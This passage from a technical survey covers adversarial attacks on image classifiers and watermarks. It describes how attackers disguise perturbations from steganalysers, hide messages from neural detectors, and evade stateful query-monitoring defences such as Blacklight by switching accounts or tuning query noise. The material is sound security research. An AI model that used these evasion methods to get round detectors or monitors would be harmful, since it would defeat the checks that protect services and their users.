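The cost wᵢ(ℓᵢ) estimates how much a change of ℓᵢ at pixel i adds to the risk of detection. The condition on L requires the image to remain misclassified. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so trying every combination is impossible even with two choices for each. Bonnet and colleagues therefore minimise Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ) + λL(ℓ), using a linear approximation of L near the attacked image so that they can solve for each pixel separately. A binary search finds the smallest λ for which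 the image is still misclassified.

One of their cost functions, MiPod, sets wᵢ(ℓ) = ℓ²/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the estimated variance of the image noise around pixel i. The best change is then

ℓᵢ = −½ · λ · gᵢ · σᵢ²

rounded to the nearest allowed whole number, where gᵢ is the gradient of L at that pixel. (The printed formula omits the minus sign.) A pixel changes a lot only if it matters to the classifier and lies in a noisy area. With the same gradient, a pixel in grass with a noise variance of 25 would ideally change 25 times as much as one in a clear sky with a variance of 1. The fast gradient sign method, by contrast, changes both by the same amount.

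Another cost function, GINA, also coordinates the changes. It divides each of the three colour channels into four interleaved grids and processes the twelve grids one after another, starting with the green ones. If most of the changed pixels nearby were increased, it divides the cost of increasing the next pixel by nine. Neighbouring pixels and colour channels therefore tend to change in the same direction. This disturbs the differences between neighbours less, as with the uniformly brighter block of pixels.

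### How well the disguise works

Bonnet and colleagues first built a stronger detector by training SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis, on 15,651 pairs of photographs and fast-gradient attacks. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected between 93.3% and 94.8% of the images from four attacks, three of which it had not trained on, so each attack does not need its own detector. The plain rich model detected only 65% to 80%. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the better results that Liu and colleagues had reported for the rich model, and suggest that their own finer attacks or the rounding may be the reason.

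They then tried to hide attacks on EfficientNet, a modern image classifier. All the attacks in the table used projected gradient descent followed by one of the rounding methods, and succeeded against the classifier about 88% of the time. The PSNR values follow from the average Euclidean size of the changes:

| Rounding method | Choices per pixel (d) | Caught by SRNet | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, no steganography | 2 | 93.3% | 61 dB |
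| HILL, a simpler texture-based cost | 4 | 85.5% | 59 dB |
| MiPod | 4 | 82.6% | 59 dB |
| GINA | 2 | 44.2% | 55 dB |
| GINA | 4 | 20.7% | 53 dB |

Moving the changes into textured areas reduced detection only slightly. Coordinating them accounted for most of the reduction, but required a far larger perturbation. The perturbation without steganography is about as large as changing one value in 21 by a single level, while the least detectable one is as large as changing more than one in three. Distortion is therefore a poor guide to detectability, and an attacker who minimises only distortion may make the perturbation easier to detect. A rich model for colour images did even worse than SRNet against GINA. It detected 81.2% of the images rounded without steganography but only about 4% or 5% of those rounded with GINA, roughly the rate at which it flags clean images.

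The chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. The paper attributes the higher figure to d = 2, but it matches the value calculated from the detection rate for d = 4. The detection rate for d = 2 gives 49%.

The experiment also weakens the argument that detection and adversarial training complement each other. Bonnet and colleagues attacked a version of EfficientNet trained on adversarial examples. The attack succeeded less often, 71.8% of the time, and needed changes about a third larger. But SRNet caught only 87.5% of these images, fewer than for the ordinary classifier. With GINA and d = 4, it caught 14.2%, and the attacker fooled both systems about 62% of the time. Part of the drop may be because SRNet had trained only on attacks against the ordinary version, but attacks on the more robust classifier were still no easier to detect.

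Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than steganalysis helps the defender. That conclusion depends on a detector that had never seen the disguised images. The 2020 results show that the disguise defeats such a detector, but not that the changes are undetectable, because the team left retraining to future work. The abstract of a later version, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, is more cautious, calling the perturbations "less statistically detectable" where the first version's abstract called them "statistically undetectable".

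### Hiding messages from a neural steganalyser

A neural steganalyser classifies images as having a hidden message or not, so adversarial attacks on image classifiers should work on it too. But a steganographer can't simply add a perturbation to an image that contains a message, because this may change the pixels that encode the message.

One solution is to perturb the image before embedding the message. *Adversarial Examples Against Deep Neural Network based Steganalysis* (2018) describes "enhanced covers", ordinary images altered so that a neural steganalyser will probably classify them as clean even after the sender has hidden a message in them. The message stays intact because the image is not altered after embedding. But detectors with hand-designed features may detect the earlier alteration, so the paper tests both kinds of detector and looks for a compromise between them.

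Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, combined the attack and the embedding in one step. In modern steganography, many different sets of small changes can encode the same message, and a coding scheme picks the set with the lowest total penalty. The sender sets separate penalties for raising and lowering each value, and can therefore reduce the penalties for changes that fool the steganalyser. The receiver does not need to know the penalties to read the message.

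Their covers are JPEG images, which store frequency coefficients instead of pixels. The method works as follows:

1. The sender computes the usual embedding costs with J-UNIWARD, a standard scheme that makes changes in textured areas cheap.
2. The sender randomly divides the coefficients into a common group and an adjustable group, and hides part of the message in the common group at the usual costs.
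3. The sender computes the gradient of the steganalyser's loss for the label "clean". For each adjustable coefficient, the sender halves the cost of the change that lowers this loss and doubles the cost of the opposite change.
4. The sender hides the rest of the message in the adjustable group at the new costs.
5. If the steganalyser still detects the message, the sender starts again with a larger adjustable group.

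Both groups carry the message, and the attack influences only the direction in which the adjustable coefficients change. The adjustable group starts empty and grows by a tenth of the image at a time, so the sender makes no more adversarial changes than necessary.

In the earlier example of random embedding, each pixel had a 5% chance of going up and the same chance of going down, and carried 0.57 bits. Under the usual rule, the probability of a change falls exponentially with its cost. If the sender halves the cost of going up, doubles the cost of going down and still embeds 0.57 bits per pixel, the chances become about 13% and 0.05%. Nearly every change now goes in the direction that fools the steganalyser, but the total number of changes rises by about a third, which is one reason to keep the adjustable group small. In the main tests, at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, adjusting at most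 a fifth of the image was enough for about three-quarters of the images. The share of changed coefficients rose only from 8.80% to 8.95%.

### What retraining does

Tang and colleagues took 500,000 photographs from ImageNet and used half of them to train the steganalyser they attacked, a neural network with 20 layers. That network missed 18.7% of messages hidden by the ordinary method and 99.6% of those hidden by the adversarial one. They then trained steganalysers on the adversarial images. The table shows the total error, which averages the rates of missed messages and false alarms, so guessing would give 50%:

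| Steganalyser | Ordinary embedding | Adversarial embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network, before retraining | 18.1% | 58.5% |
| Same type of network, trained on the method tested | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| GFR, 17,000 hand-designed features, trained on the method tested | 30.4% | 34.2% |
| DCTR, 8,000 hand-designed features, trained on the method tested | 36.3% | 37.9% |

Retraining removed most, but not all, of the advantage. At the same risk of detection, the adversarial method could hide about a third more data than the ordinary one. This remaining gain also appears with the retrained steganalysers and those that use hand-designed features, so fooling one particular network can't explain it. Tang and colleagues found that the average GFR features of the adversarial images were closer to those of clean images, by about a fifth on their measure, even though more coefficients had changed.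 A good steganalyser has learned what natural images look like, so the sender can use its gradient to help preserve that appearance.

However, the gain is easy to lose. When Tang and colleagues made half of the coefficients adjustable in every image, the retrained network's error fell back to 18.7%, the same as for ordinary steganography. When they made 30% adjustable and always used the same positions, the error fell to 14.6%, worse than without the attack. The network had apparently learned the positions without being given them.

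The two sides also took turns for five rounds. In each round the sender attacked the latest steganalyser, which missed at least 97.6% of the messages. Retraining then brought the total error down to between 23.2% and 26.3%. Whoever moved last had a large advantage, and the steganalyst did slightly better in the last two rounds than in the first three.

The sender can prepare for retraining by taking earlier detectors into account. In *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019) used a min-max strategy, in which the sender chooses, at each step, the image that is hardest for the best available detector. They proved that the process converges. The strategy raised the error of a neural steganalyser from 7% to 20%. It also raised the error of a linear classifier with GFR features from 10% to 23%, although the sender had not attacked that classifier.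 These gains are larger than those of Tang and colleagues, though the two studies started from different error rates.

More recent improvements are smaller. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Decoupled framework for non-additive adversarial image steganography*, combined adversarial embedding with costs that account for changes to neighbouring pixels, much as GINA does. This improved security against retrained steganalysers by about 1% to 3% over costs that treat each pixel separately.

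These experiments are the closest guide to what would happen if Bonnet and colleagues retrained their detector on disguised adversarial images. It would probably recover much of its accuracy, but that wouldn't necessarily make it good enough to protect a classifier. The retrained steganography detector in the study by Tang and colleagues still missed 24.2% of the messages and flagged 27.4% of clean images, and few services could reject that many of their users' photographs.

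### Detection in 2026

Older hand-designed features can still detect many new steganographic schemes. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) tested neural networks that hide one picture inside another. The Spatial Rich Model of 2012, combined with a standard classifier, detected all but one of the schemes with more than 99% accuracy and the remaining one with 80%. Hiding a whole picture requires a large payload, so these schemes are easier to detect than the short messages and coordinated perturbations above. The result mainly shows that changes can be detectable even when a network is trained to make them invisible.

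A steganalyst may also need only a small number of examples. In *StegGNN* (2026), SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of clean and altered images to exceed 95% accuracy against a new scheme. Anyone with a copy of the software could produce that many quickly. The paper presents the requirement as an obstacle for the steganalyst, which it is for somebody who has only intercepted images and never sees the originals. A company that wants to train a detector on a published adversarial attack could also produce the pairs quickly.

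Most of these tests involve a sender who doesn't adapt to the detector. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), which evaluates the hiding of harmful pictures and instructions, explicitly does not assume that the sender knows the exact detector, its training data or its threshold. That is a reasonable model of many real users. Tang and colleagues' 99.6% miss rate required full access to the steganalyser's gradients, so results from one setting don't predict results in the other.

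Detectors of adversarial images have also continued to use ideas from steganalysis. *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (2021) uses one network branch for the picture's colours and another for its noise, and a further network combines their evidence. Evading detection is still an open problem for attacks that have to transfer to unknown networks, according to Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *CAA*. They argue that existing adversarial examples differ considerably from clean images in a network's feature space, and propose an attack that reduces this difference. An attacker who has to push an image far past the decision boundary to fool an unknown model has less freedom to hide than the white-box attacker of Bonnet and colleagues.

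The same kind of test applies to watermark removal. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) compares images before and after several removal attacks, measures how much of each change lies at each spatial frequency, and compares this spectrum with that of ordinary differences between images. The spectrum of one attack, UnMarker, differed from those of the other attacks and, at high frequencies, from ordinary variation. An attacker may therefore erase a watermark and still leave evidence of the removal. But the measurement uses both versions of each image and averages over many images, while an investigator usually has only the attacked version of a single image. Ordinary processing can also leave similar traces, since JPEG compression weakens fine detail too.

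## Defences taken from watermarking to protect classifiers

Oracle attacks on watermarks date from 1997, so watermark designers had about twenty years to try defences before label-only attacks on classifiers became common. Quiring and colleagues collected these defences and asked which would also protect a classifier. Some monitor queries for suspicious sequences, while others randomise the detector's answers or make its decision boundary more complex. Taran and colleagues separately borrowed the idea of using a secret key.

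### Counting queries near the boundary

Quiring and colleagues write a stateful defence as

g′(xₜ) = ψ(g(xₜ), m(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₗ))

where g is the ordinary detector and m is a second program that examines the current query and the l queries before it. The function ψ passes on the detector's answer unless m raises an alarm, in which case it blocks the user or returns misleading answers. Replacing g with a classifier f gives the same defence for machine learning.

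One version of m counts queries that fall close to the decision boundary. In the earlier linear example, with its threshold of 0.5, fewer than one benign image in a hundred scores between 0.45 and 0.55. An attacker who has found the boundary and is measuring its direction sends almost every query in that range.

Another version detects line searches, such as a binary search between two images, in which every query lies on the straight line joining them. Three unrelated photographs practically never lie on one line, so a defender who keeps recent queries can recognise the pattern. Barni, Tondi and other watermarking researchers published detectors for both kinds of behaviour between 2014 and 2017.

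Quiring and colleagues tested the counting method on decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether a wine contains more than 11% alcohol. Each path ends in a leaf, which gives the answer for one box-shaped region of the feature space. Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2016 how to steal such trees from the online service BigML. The service returned a confidence score with each answer, which the attacker used to tell the leaves apart. Starting in one leaf, the attacker holds all features but one fixed and uses binary search to find where the leaf ends. This also reveals neighbouring leaves, which the attacker explores in the same way.

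The defence draws a margin around every boundary, with a width that depends on how the training data are distributed. For each leaf, it computes the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside, and it raises an alarm if the average over all leaves exceeds 0.3. Quiring and colleagues trained each tree on half of a dataset and used the other half to simulate an honest user, whose ratio never rose above 0.2. The results are averages over five runs:

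| Dataset | Leaves in the tree | Queries for full extraction, no defence | Queries before blocking | Leaves recovered | Leaves recovered with 40 random cover queries per attack query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 11% |

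Once the alarm had gone off, returning random answers worked as well as blocking. The binary searches kept finding boundaries that didn't exist, and after a million queries the attacker had learned nothing more about the tree.

The last column shows an attacker who tries to lower the ratio by sending random queries that should fall outside the margins. Quiring and colleagues write that this attacker recovered only half of the leaves, but their results range from 8% to the complete Iris tree. On Wine Quality, the random queries did not help. The attacker sent 37,406 queries before the defence blocked access, but only about 900 were real attack queries, roughly as many as without the random ones. This strategy is difficult because the attacker has to keep the ratio low in almost every leaf, while random feature values may land in only a few of them.

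Real data make much better cover queries. An attacker who held half of the training data and sent 40 cover queries per attack query recovered every leaf in all five datasets. With the same number of cover queries, an attacker with a tenth of the data recovered 43% of the Wine Quality tree, and one with a fifth recovered 91%. For an attacker with half of the data, five cover queries per attack query were enough on Wine Quality, which would raise the number of queries needed for extraction from about 9,600 to about 58,000.

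The gap between 0.2 and 0.3 is also narrow. The simulated honest users sent at most about 800 queries each, drawn from the same source as the training data. A real customer with unusual data, such as a lender whose applicants cluster around the approval threshold, could trigger a false alarm.

### Comparing queries with one another

The next stateful defences protected neural networks from evasion by comparing queries with one another instead of with the boundary. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) based their defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* on the observation that an attacker who estimates a slope has to send many nearly identical images. They believed their scheme was the first to detect such attacks from the query history, and their review of related work doesn't mention watermarking.

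Their detector passes each image through a neural network that reduces it to 256 numbers. They trained this encoder to give similar numbers for an image and for rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. The service stores these numbers for each account's queries and computes the average distance from a new query to the 50 nearest earlier ones. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears its history. The threshold would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

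In tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms. The NES attack, which estimates gradients from random samples, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. In both cases, the number of alarms is about the number of queries divided by 51. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can judge the next one, so it must have raised almost every alarm as soon as it could.

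Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence with "query blinding", which alters each image before submission so that it no longer resembles earlier ones but still receives the same label. Their best version, which used a neural network to alter the images, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms per adversarial example. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, it triggered only 12, so the encoder meant an attacker would need about eight times as many accounts. An attacker could avoid alarms by sending enough unrelated images to push old queries out of the history. With a history of 10,000 queries and the prices of Google's image service at the time, one adversarial example would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 for an undefended classifier.

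Because no query monitor can detect a transfer attack, Chen and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. This cut the success rate of a transferred fast gradient attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their defence compares each query with the queries of all users and rejects suspicious ones instead of closing accounts. To make this fast enough, it reduces every image to a short fingerprint:

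1. The service rounds the pixel values to steps of 50, which removes most small perturbations.
2. It lists the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large images).
3. It combines each run with a secret random number, the salt, and applies a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint, and rejects the image if more than 25 of them match those of any earlier query.

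A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,053 such runs, and a pixel value that changes after rounding affects only 20 of them. Two similar images therefore have nearly the same fingerprint. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't work out which hashes the service will keep. This method also had a forerunner in watermarking. Quiring and colleagues list a 2005 defence by Venturini that used hashing to recognise similar queries.

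Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. None succeeded against their defence, even when the attacker continued after rejections. Against the detector of Chen and colleagues, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time because it flagged less than 2% of their queries. But that detector relies on closing the attacker's account and clears its query history after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51. The comparison mainly shows that closing accounts doesn't stop attackers who can open new ones for free.

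Blacklight periodically deletes its stored fingerprints, so an attacker can stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest successful attack would take about three years.

### Using the defence as an oracle

A rejection also reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so the defence has its own decision boundary, which an attacker can find by sending queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attacker first sends noisy copies of an image and adjusts the strength of the noise until the service accepts enough of them. The attacker then runs an ordinary query attack with samples and steps of that size, and draws another query whenever the service rejects one.

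The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is running, or whether there is one at all. These are the results against Blacklight on ImageNet, with query counts averaged over successful attacks:

| Attack | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| SurFree | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Square, which changes random square patches | 0% | 84% | 173 |
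| HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Feng and colleagues broke all four defences they tested, each with at least one attack that succeeded 99% of the time or more. They got past the detector of Chen and colleagues by switching accounts, and the SurFree attack needs so few queries that three accounts were enough. At the prices of commercial services, getting past the defences added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

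Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold increased its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with another defence, PIHA, also failed. Feng and colleagues considered returning random labels instead of rejections, the method that had protected the decision trees. They pointed out that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution. An honest user who sent the same photograph twice might also receive a wrong label, which would make the photograph an adversarial example with no perturbation.

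Blinding failed where this attack succeeded because it applies changes of a fixed kind without measuring how large they need to be. The changes must be large enough to escape detection but small enough to leave the answers useful. Feng and colleagues measured this and found that the range between the two limits was wide enough for the attack to work.

### Stateful defences in 2026

A defence can also fail by flagging innocent users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises earlier systems for comparing one pair of queries at a time, because harmless images are sometimes very similar and adaptive attackers can tune their queries to stay just below the threshold. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured false alarms by sending Blacklight sequences of stills from a fixed camera, which share most of their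 background. In their two experiments, Blacklight flagged 100 and 96 out of 100 sequences as attacks. After they tuned it to stop these false alarms, it caught only 53% and 41% of real attacks.

Lee and colleagues also found a simple way to evade Blacklight. Changing one pixel value in every run by a full rounding step alters nearly every hash. The altered images are noisy, but the attacker uses them only for measurement.

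Their own defence first uses larger rounding steps and extra randomness to look for similar queries, then examines how the classifier's score for the original class changes over time. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, and a standard statistical test can detect the correlation between successive scores. The test relies on scores for honest camera images not drifting. That seems doubtful for a video of a slowly moving car, but none of the 100 camera sequences in either experiment triggered an alarm. Averaged over five attacks, the defence caught all attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the others.

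The adaptive attack of Feng and colleagues never succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first phase alone. This result may overstate the defence's strength, because Lee and colleagues' version of the attack also failed completely against the original Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two methods. The experiments used only 20 images from each dataset, and no attack targeted the test for drift. An attacker might weaken that test by shuffling the queries, because HopSkipJump can query the random directions it samples around one boundary point in any order.

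Another defence taken from watermarking counts queries near the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues describe a classifier version that flags an account if the two most likely classes are nearly tied in many of its queries. They object that the flag may come too late, because an attacker who has reached the boundary is close to success and can continue from another account.

Attacks have improved along with these defences. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that adding randomness to a new label-only attack was enough to evade Blacklight, which detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. For now, query monitoring stops attackers who use standard software and makes attacks harder for others. No stateful defence has yet withstood several independent attempts to break it.

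### Random and complicated boundaries

Watermark designers also tried to make individual answers less informative. One method runs several detectors, each on a random subset of the pixels, and combines their outputs, for instance by taking the median. Machine learning researchers developed the same defence with classifiers that each use a random subset of the features. In either case, the attacker can't be sure whether a particular pixel or feature matters.

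Another method returns arbitrary answers in a random region around the boundary. Broken Arrows also adds uncertainty by choosing among 30 patterns, called a union of watermarks. A classifier could similarly use the input to choose one network from a group, but Quiring and colleagues knew of no one who had tried this.

Other designs make the boundary harder to follow. In 2002, Mansour and Tewfik proposed replacing a smooth boundary with a fractal one, which no finite number of measured points can describe exactly. Broken Arrows has "snake traps", small indentations in the boundary meant to catch the random walks that attackers use to explore the marked region along its edge.

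Randomness turned out to be a weak protection. El Choubassi and Moulin showed in 2009 that an attacker can work with a surrogate boundary instead of the hidden one. The surrogate consists of the points where the detector outputs "marked" with some fixed probability p. To estimate this probability at a point, the attacker repeats the query r times and counts the positive answers. The typical error is

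√(p(1 − p)/r)

which for p = ½ and 100 repetitions is five percentage points. If the service always gives the same answer to the same image, the attacker can add a little fresh noise to each copy.

In the linear example, suppose that the chance of a positive answer depends only on the correlation with the secret pattern. The surrogate boundary is then parallel to the real one, so an attacker can still recover the pattern from its direction. The defence only multiplies the number of queries needed by a constant. Complicated boundaries don't stop the Blind Newton attack either. According to Quiring and colleagues, watermarking researchers concluded that these defences only slow attacks, and turned to monitoring queries instead.

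Machine learning learned the same lesson nine years after El Choubassi and Moulin. Many defences of the time made gradients random, jagged or impossible to compute, and standard attacks failed against them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random choices:

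(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ(x), y)

where fᵢ is the classifier with its i-th random setting. This is the attack on the surrogate boundary again, with gradients in place of yes-or-no answers. For jagged functions, they computed the gradient through a smooth approximation, much as Blind Newton follows the outline of a fractal.

Snake traps suit a classifier even less than a watermark detector. A watermark designer can put the indentations in a part of the media space that few ordinary images reach. A classifier's boundary lies very close to ordinary photographs, so an indentation that cuts into a class brings the boundary even closer to some of that class's images. The trap might slow an attacker's search but also reduce the size of the smallest harmful perturbation.

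Averaging removes only random errors. Some defences instead distort a classifier's scores in a fixed way, so that the scores seem to improve when the attacker moves in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that one such defence remained effective against averaging and against an attack designed to learn its pattern. The paper attributes this to the persistent bias in the scores, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't prove the cause. If the defence leaves the labels unchanged, it has no direct effect on attacks that use only labels. An attacker who suspects false scores can therefore ignore them and use a label-only attack, which needs more queries.

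### Classifiers with a secret key

A watermark's owner can publish everything except the key. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Diversification*, tried to give classifiers the same advantage. Their system processes each image in several channels. Every channel converts the image to frequencies, alters them in a way that depends on its secret key, and passes the result to a network trained with that key. The system then adds up the channels' scores:

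f(x) = the class c with the largest Σⱼ Fⱼ,꜀(Tⱼ(x))

where Tⱼ is the secret transformation in channel j and Fⱼ,꜀ is that channel's score for class c. The attacker may know the architecture, the training data and the method, but not the keys or what happens inside the running system. The keys stay the same during training and use, so each network can adapt to its own transformation. This distinguishes the design from defences that add fresh noise to every query. Averaging repeated answers achieves nothing here because the answers don't vary.

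How much secrecy buys depends on what the networks learn. Suppose that the transformation flips the signs of a secret half of the pixel values (after subtracting the average) and that the classifier is linear. Training on the flipped images will produce flipped weights. Multiplying a flipped pixel by a flipped weight gives the same product as before, so

w′·T(x) = w·x

and the complete system computes exactly what it would have computed without a key. An attacker can train an ordinary linear classifier on the same data and get the right gradient. A new watermark key produces an independent pattern, but changing a classifier's key doesn't change what dogs look like.

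Image networks are nonlinear and detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. A secret transformation can break up these patterns, so networks with different keys may learn different functions. Perturbations then transfer less well between them. But the transformation can also make the images harder to classify, which is one reason to combine several channels.

An attacker who lacks only the key can choose random keys, train a classifier for each, and look for one perturbation that fools them all, as Hu and colleagues did with watermark decoders. The key also doesn't hide the system's answers, so an attacker could still search for the decision boundary by querying the system. In their follow-up, *Machine Learning Through Cryptographic Glasses* (2020), Taran and colleagues tested transferred gradient attacks and black-box attacks without gradients, and reported high robustness. Those tests are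 weaker evidence than the failure of an attack designed specifically for keyed systems.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) designed such an attack in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, which trains an approximation of the secret transformation and computes gradients through it. The attack defeated an existing key-based defence. It was less effective against a new defence they proposed, whose key is the random seed of a small network that encodes each image. The result shows that an attacker may not need the exact key, but it doesn't establish how well every keyed design would resist such attacks.

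Stateful defences also depend on secrets, but protecting those secrets has not been enough to prevent attacks. Chen and colleagues keep their similarity encoder private. They estimate that an attacker who probes it by getting accounts closed learns at most about 5.6 bits per account, so reconstructing it would take thousands of accounts. Blacklight draws a new salt at every reset, so its secret is as easy to renew as a watermark key. Feng and colleagues got past both defences without recovering either secret, because they only had to learn how different two queries must be for the service to accept both.

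## Defences taken from machine learning to protect watermarks

Watermark designers have also borrowed defences from machine learning. One withholds correct answers from an attacker who submits strange images. Another trains the encoder and decoder against the worst change that a search can find. A third uses a proof that no sufficiently small change can alter the detector's decision.

### Random answers for implausible images

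An ordinary detector gives correct results even for the badly damaged images that an oracle attacker uses to test it. In 2015, Biggio and other machine-learning researchers published a classifier that makes such tests harder. It combines a two-class classifier with a one-class model, which learns what normal inputs look like.

Quiring and colleagues transferred this idea to watermarks as the "1½-detector". For each marked image, the owner creates harmless variants by compressing it, adding or removing noise, and changing its brightness or contrast. The detector then computes the average distance from a query q to the three nearest variants:

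d(q) = (1/3D) · Σ ‖z − q‖, summed over the three nearest variants z

D is the largest possible distance between two images, so d lies between 0 and 1. If d reaches a threshold, the detector returns a random answer. Otherwise it looks for the watermark as usual.

They put a linear watermark in 50 greyscale photographs of 128 × 128 pixels and ran the Blind Newton attack on each:

| Threshold | Harmless variants rejected | Marks removed |
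|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary detector) | – | All |
| 0.31 or 0.46 | None | 6% |
| 0.18 or 0.23 | None | None |
| 0.12 | 0.14% | None |
| 0.03 | 2.27% | None |
| 0.02 | 4.47% | None |

At thresholds of 0.23 and below, the random answers ruined the attack's estimate of the slope every time, so the attack never converged on the secret pattern.

These thresholds are looser than they seem. D is the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture, so a threshold of 0.18 accepts images that differ from the nearest variants by a typical 46 grey levels. The defence still works because a random change must be very large to remove a linear watermark, with an amplitude of about 128 grey levels in the earlier linear example.

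But the looseness helps an attacker who works on a substitute model. The search runs on the attacker's own computer and doesn't need the detector's answers. Judging by the attacks on Broken Arrows, the finished image differs from the marked one by only three or four grey levels. The 1½-detector would usually accept such an image as plausible and correctly report that it has no watermark. Regeneration attacks don't need the detector's answers either.

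An oracle attacker could also adapt. The attacker could start from a compressed copy that already escapes detection, as in the query attack of Jiang and colleagues, and such a copy may well count as plausible. The attacker could also learn from the random answers, because if several nearly identical images receive different answers, they probably lie outside the normal region. Quiring and colleagues did not test either method.

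The defence is also hard to use in a public detector. The owner has to store variants of every marked image, and the reported error rates cover only other variants of the same 50 photographs. An unrelated photograph would not be close to any stored variant, so the detector would answer at random. If the random answers are evenly split, it would report a watermark in about half of such photographs. A real service would first have to recognise which of its own images a query came from, and it would then have little need for the watermark to identify a copy.

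### Training against the worst case

In machine learning, adversarial training means searching for the most harmful change to each training image and teaching the network to withstand it. Watermarking papers often use the term for something weaker. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses it for adding random Gaussian noise to marked images during training, much like HiDDeN's noise layers. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) uses it for a critic network, like HiDDeN's adversary, which makes the mark less visible but doesn't teach the decoder to survive an attack. The 2026 scheme of Rebuffi and colleagues uses both ordinary edits and a critic, but doesn't search for a worst case.

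Wen and Aydore (2019), in *ROMark*, built on the comparison by Quiring and colleagues and introduced the worst-case search. For n images xᵢ with messages mᵢ, they train an encoder E and a decoder D to

minimise (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max L(D(x′), mᵢ) + ‖E(xᵢ, mᵢ) − xᵢ‖² ], with the maximum over all x′ in Uᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the set of attacked versions of the marked image, and L measures the errors in the decoded message, though the full loss also includes a critic. The inner search finds the version that causes the most decoding errors, and training then adjusts both networks to reduce them. Mądry and colleagues solved the same min-max problem for classifiers, but someone who defends a classifier can only move its decision boundary, while a watermark designer can also move the marked images away from the boundary.

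ROMark's attacks are all ordinary distortions, such as cropping, blur and JPEG compression. It tries several strengths of each, for example JPEG qualities from 50 to 100 in steps of 10, and keeps the most damaging. HiDDeN, the baseline, trained with mostly fixed strengths. With 30-bit messages and training on all the distortions, ROMark decoded more bits correctly than HiDDeN at every strength tested.

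This did not reduce image quality overall. The PSNR rose from 24.6 to 27.8 dB for the versions trained on all distortions, though it fell from 24.8 to 23.7 dB for those trained only on blur. But both schemes changed the images heavily, since even 27.8 dB corresponds to an error of about 10 grey levels. Wen and Aydore didn't test an attacker who follows the decoder's gradient.

In a 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues included an evasion attack among the distortions used in training. An attacker then needed larger changes to escape detection, but these changes were still small enough to preserve the image's quality.

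### Moving the images instead of the boundary

In *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that joint training fails partly because it changes the decoder too much. When they trained the encoder and decoder of MBRS, an existing neural watermark, against all their attacks at once, the share of bits decoded correctly from unattacked images dropped to about 94%. Their alternative, AdvMark (unrelated to the deepfake method of that name), works in two stages.

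The first stage mainly trains the encoder. For each batch of images, an attack with access to the decoder changes each pixel by at most 20 grey levels to try to make about half of the bits wrong. The encoder then learns to produce marked images on which this attack fails. After ten such updates, the decoder is updated once, but only if it still reads less than 95% of the attacked bits correctly.

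The second stage optimises each marked image separately against ordinary distortions and regeneration by a diffusion model. It also penalises moving far from the first stage's result, and stops before the PSNR falls below 36 dB. The table gives the share of bits decoded correctly after three kinds of attack:

| Training of MBRS | PSNR | JPEG | Regeneration | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
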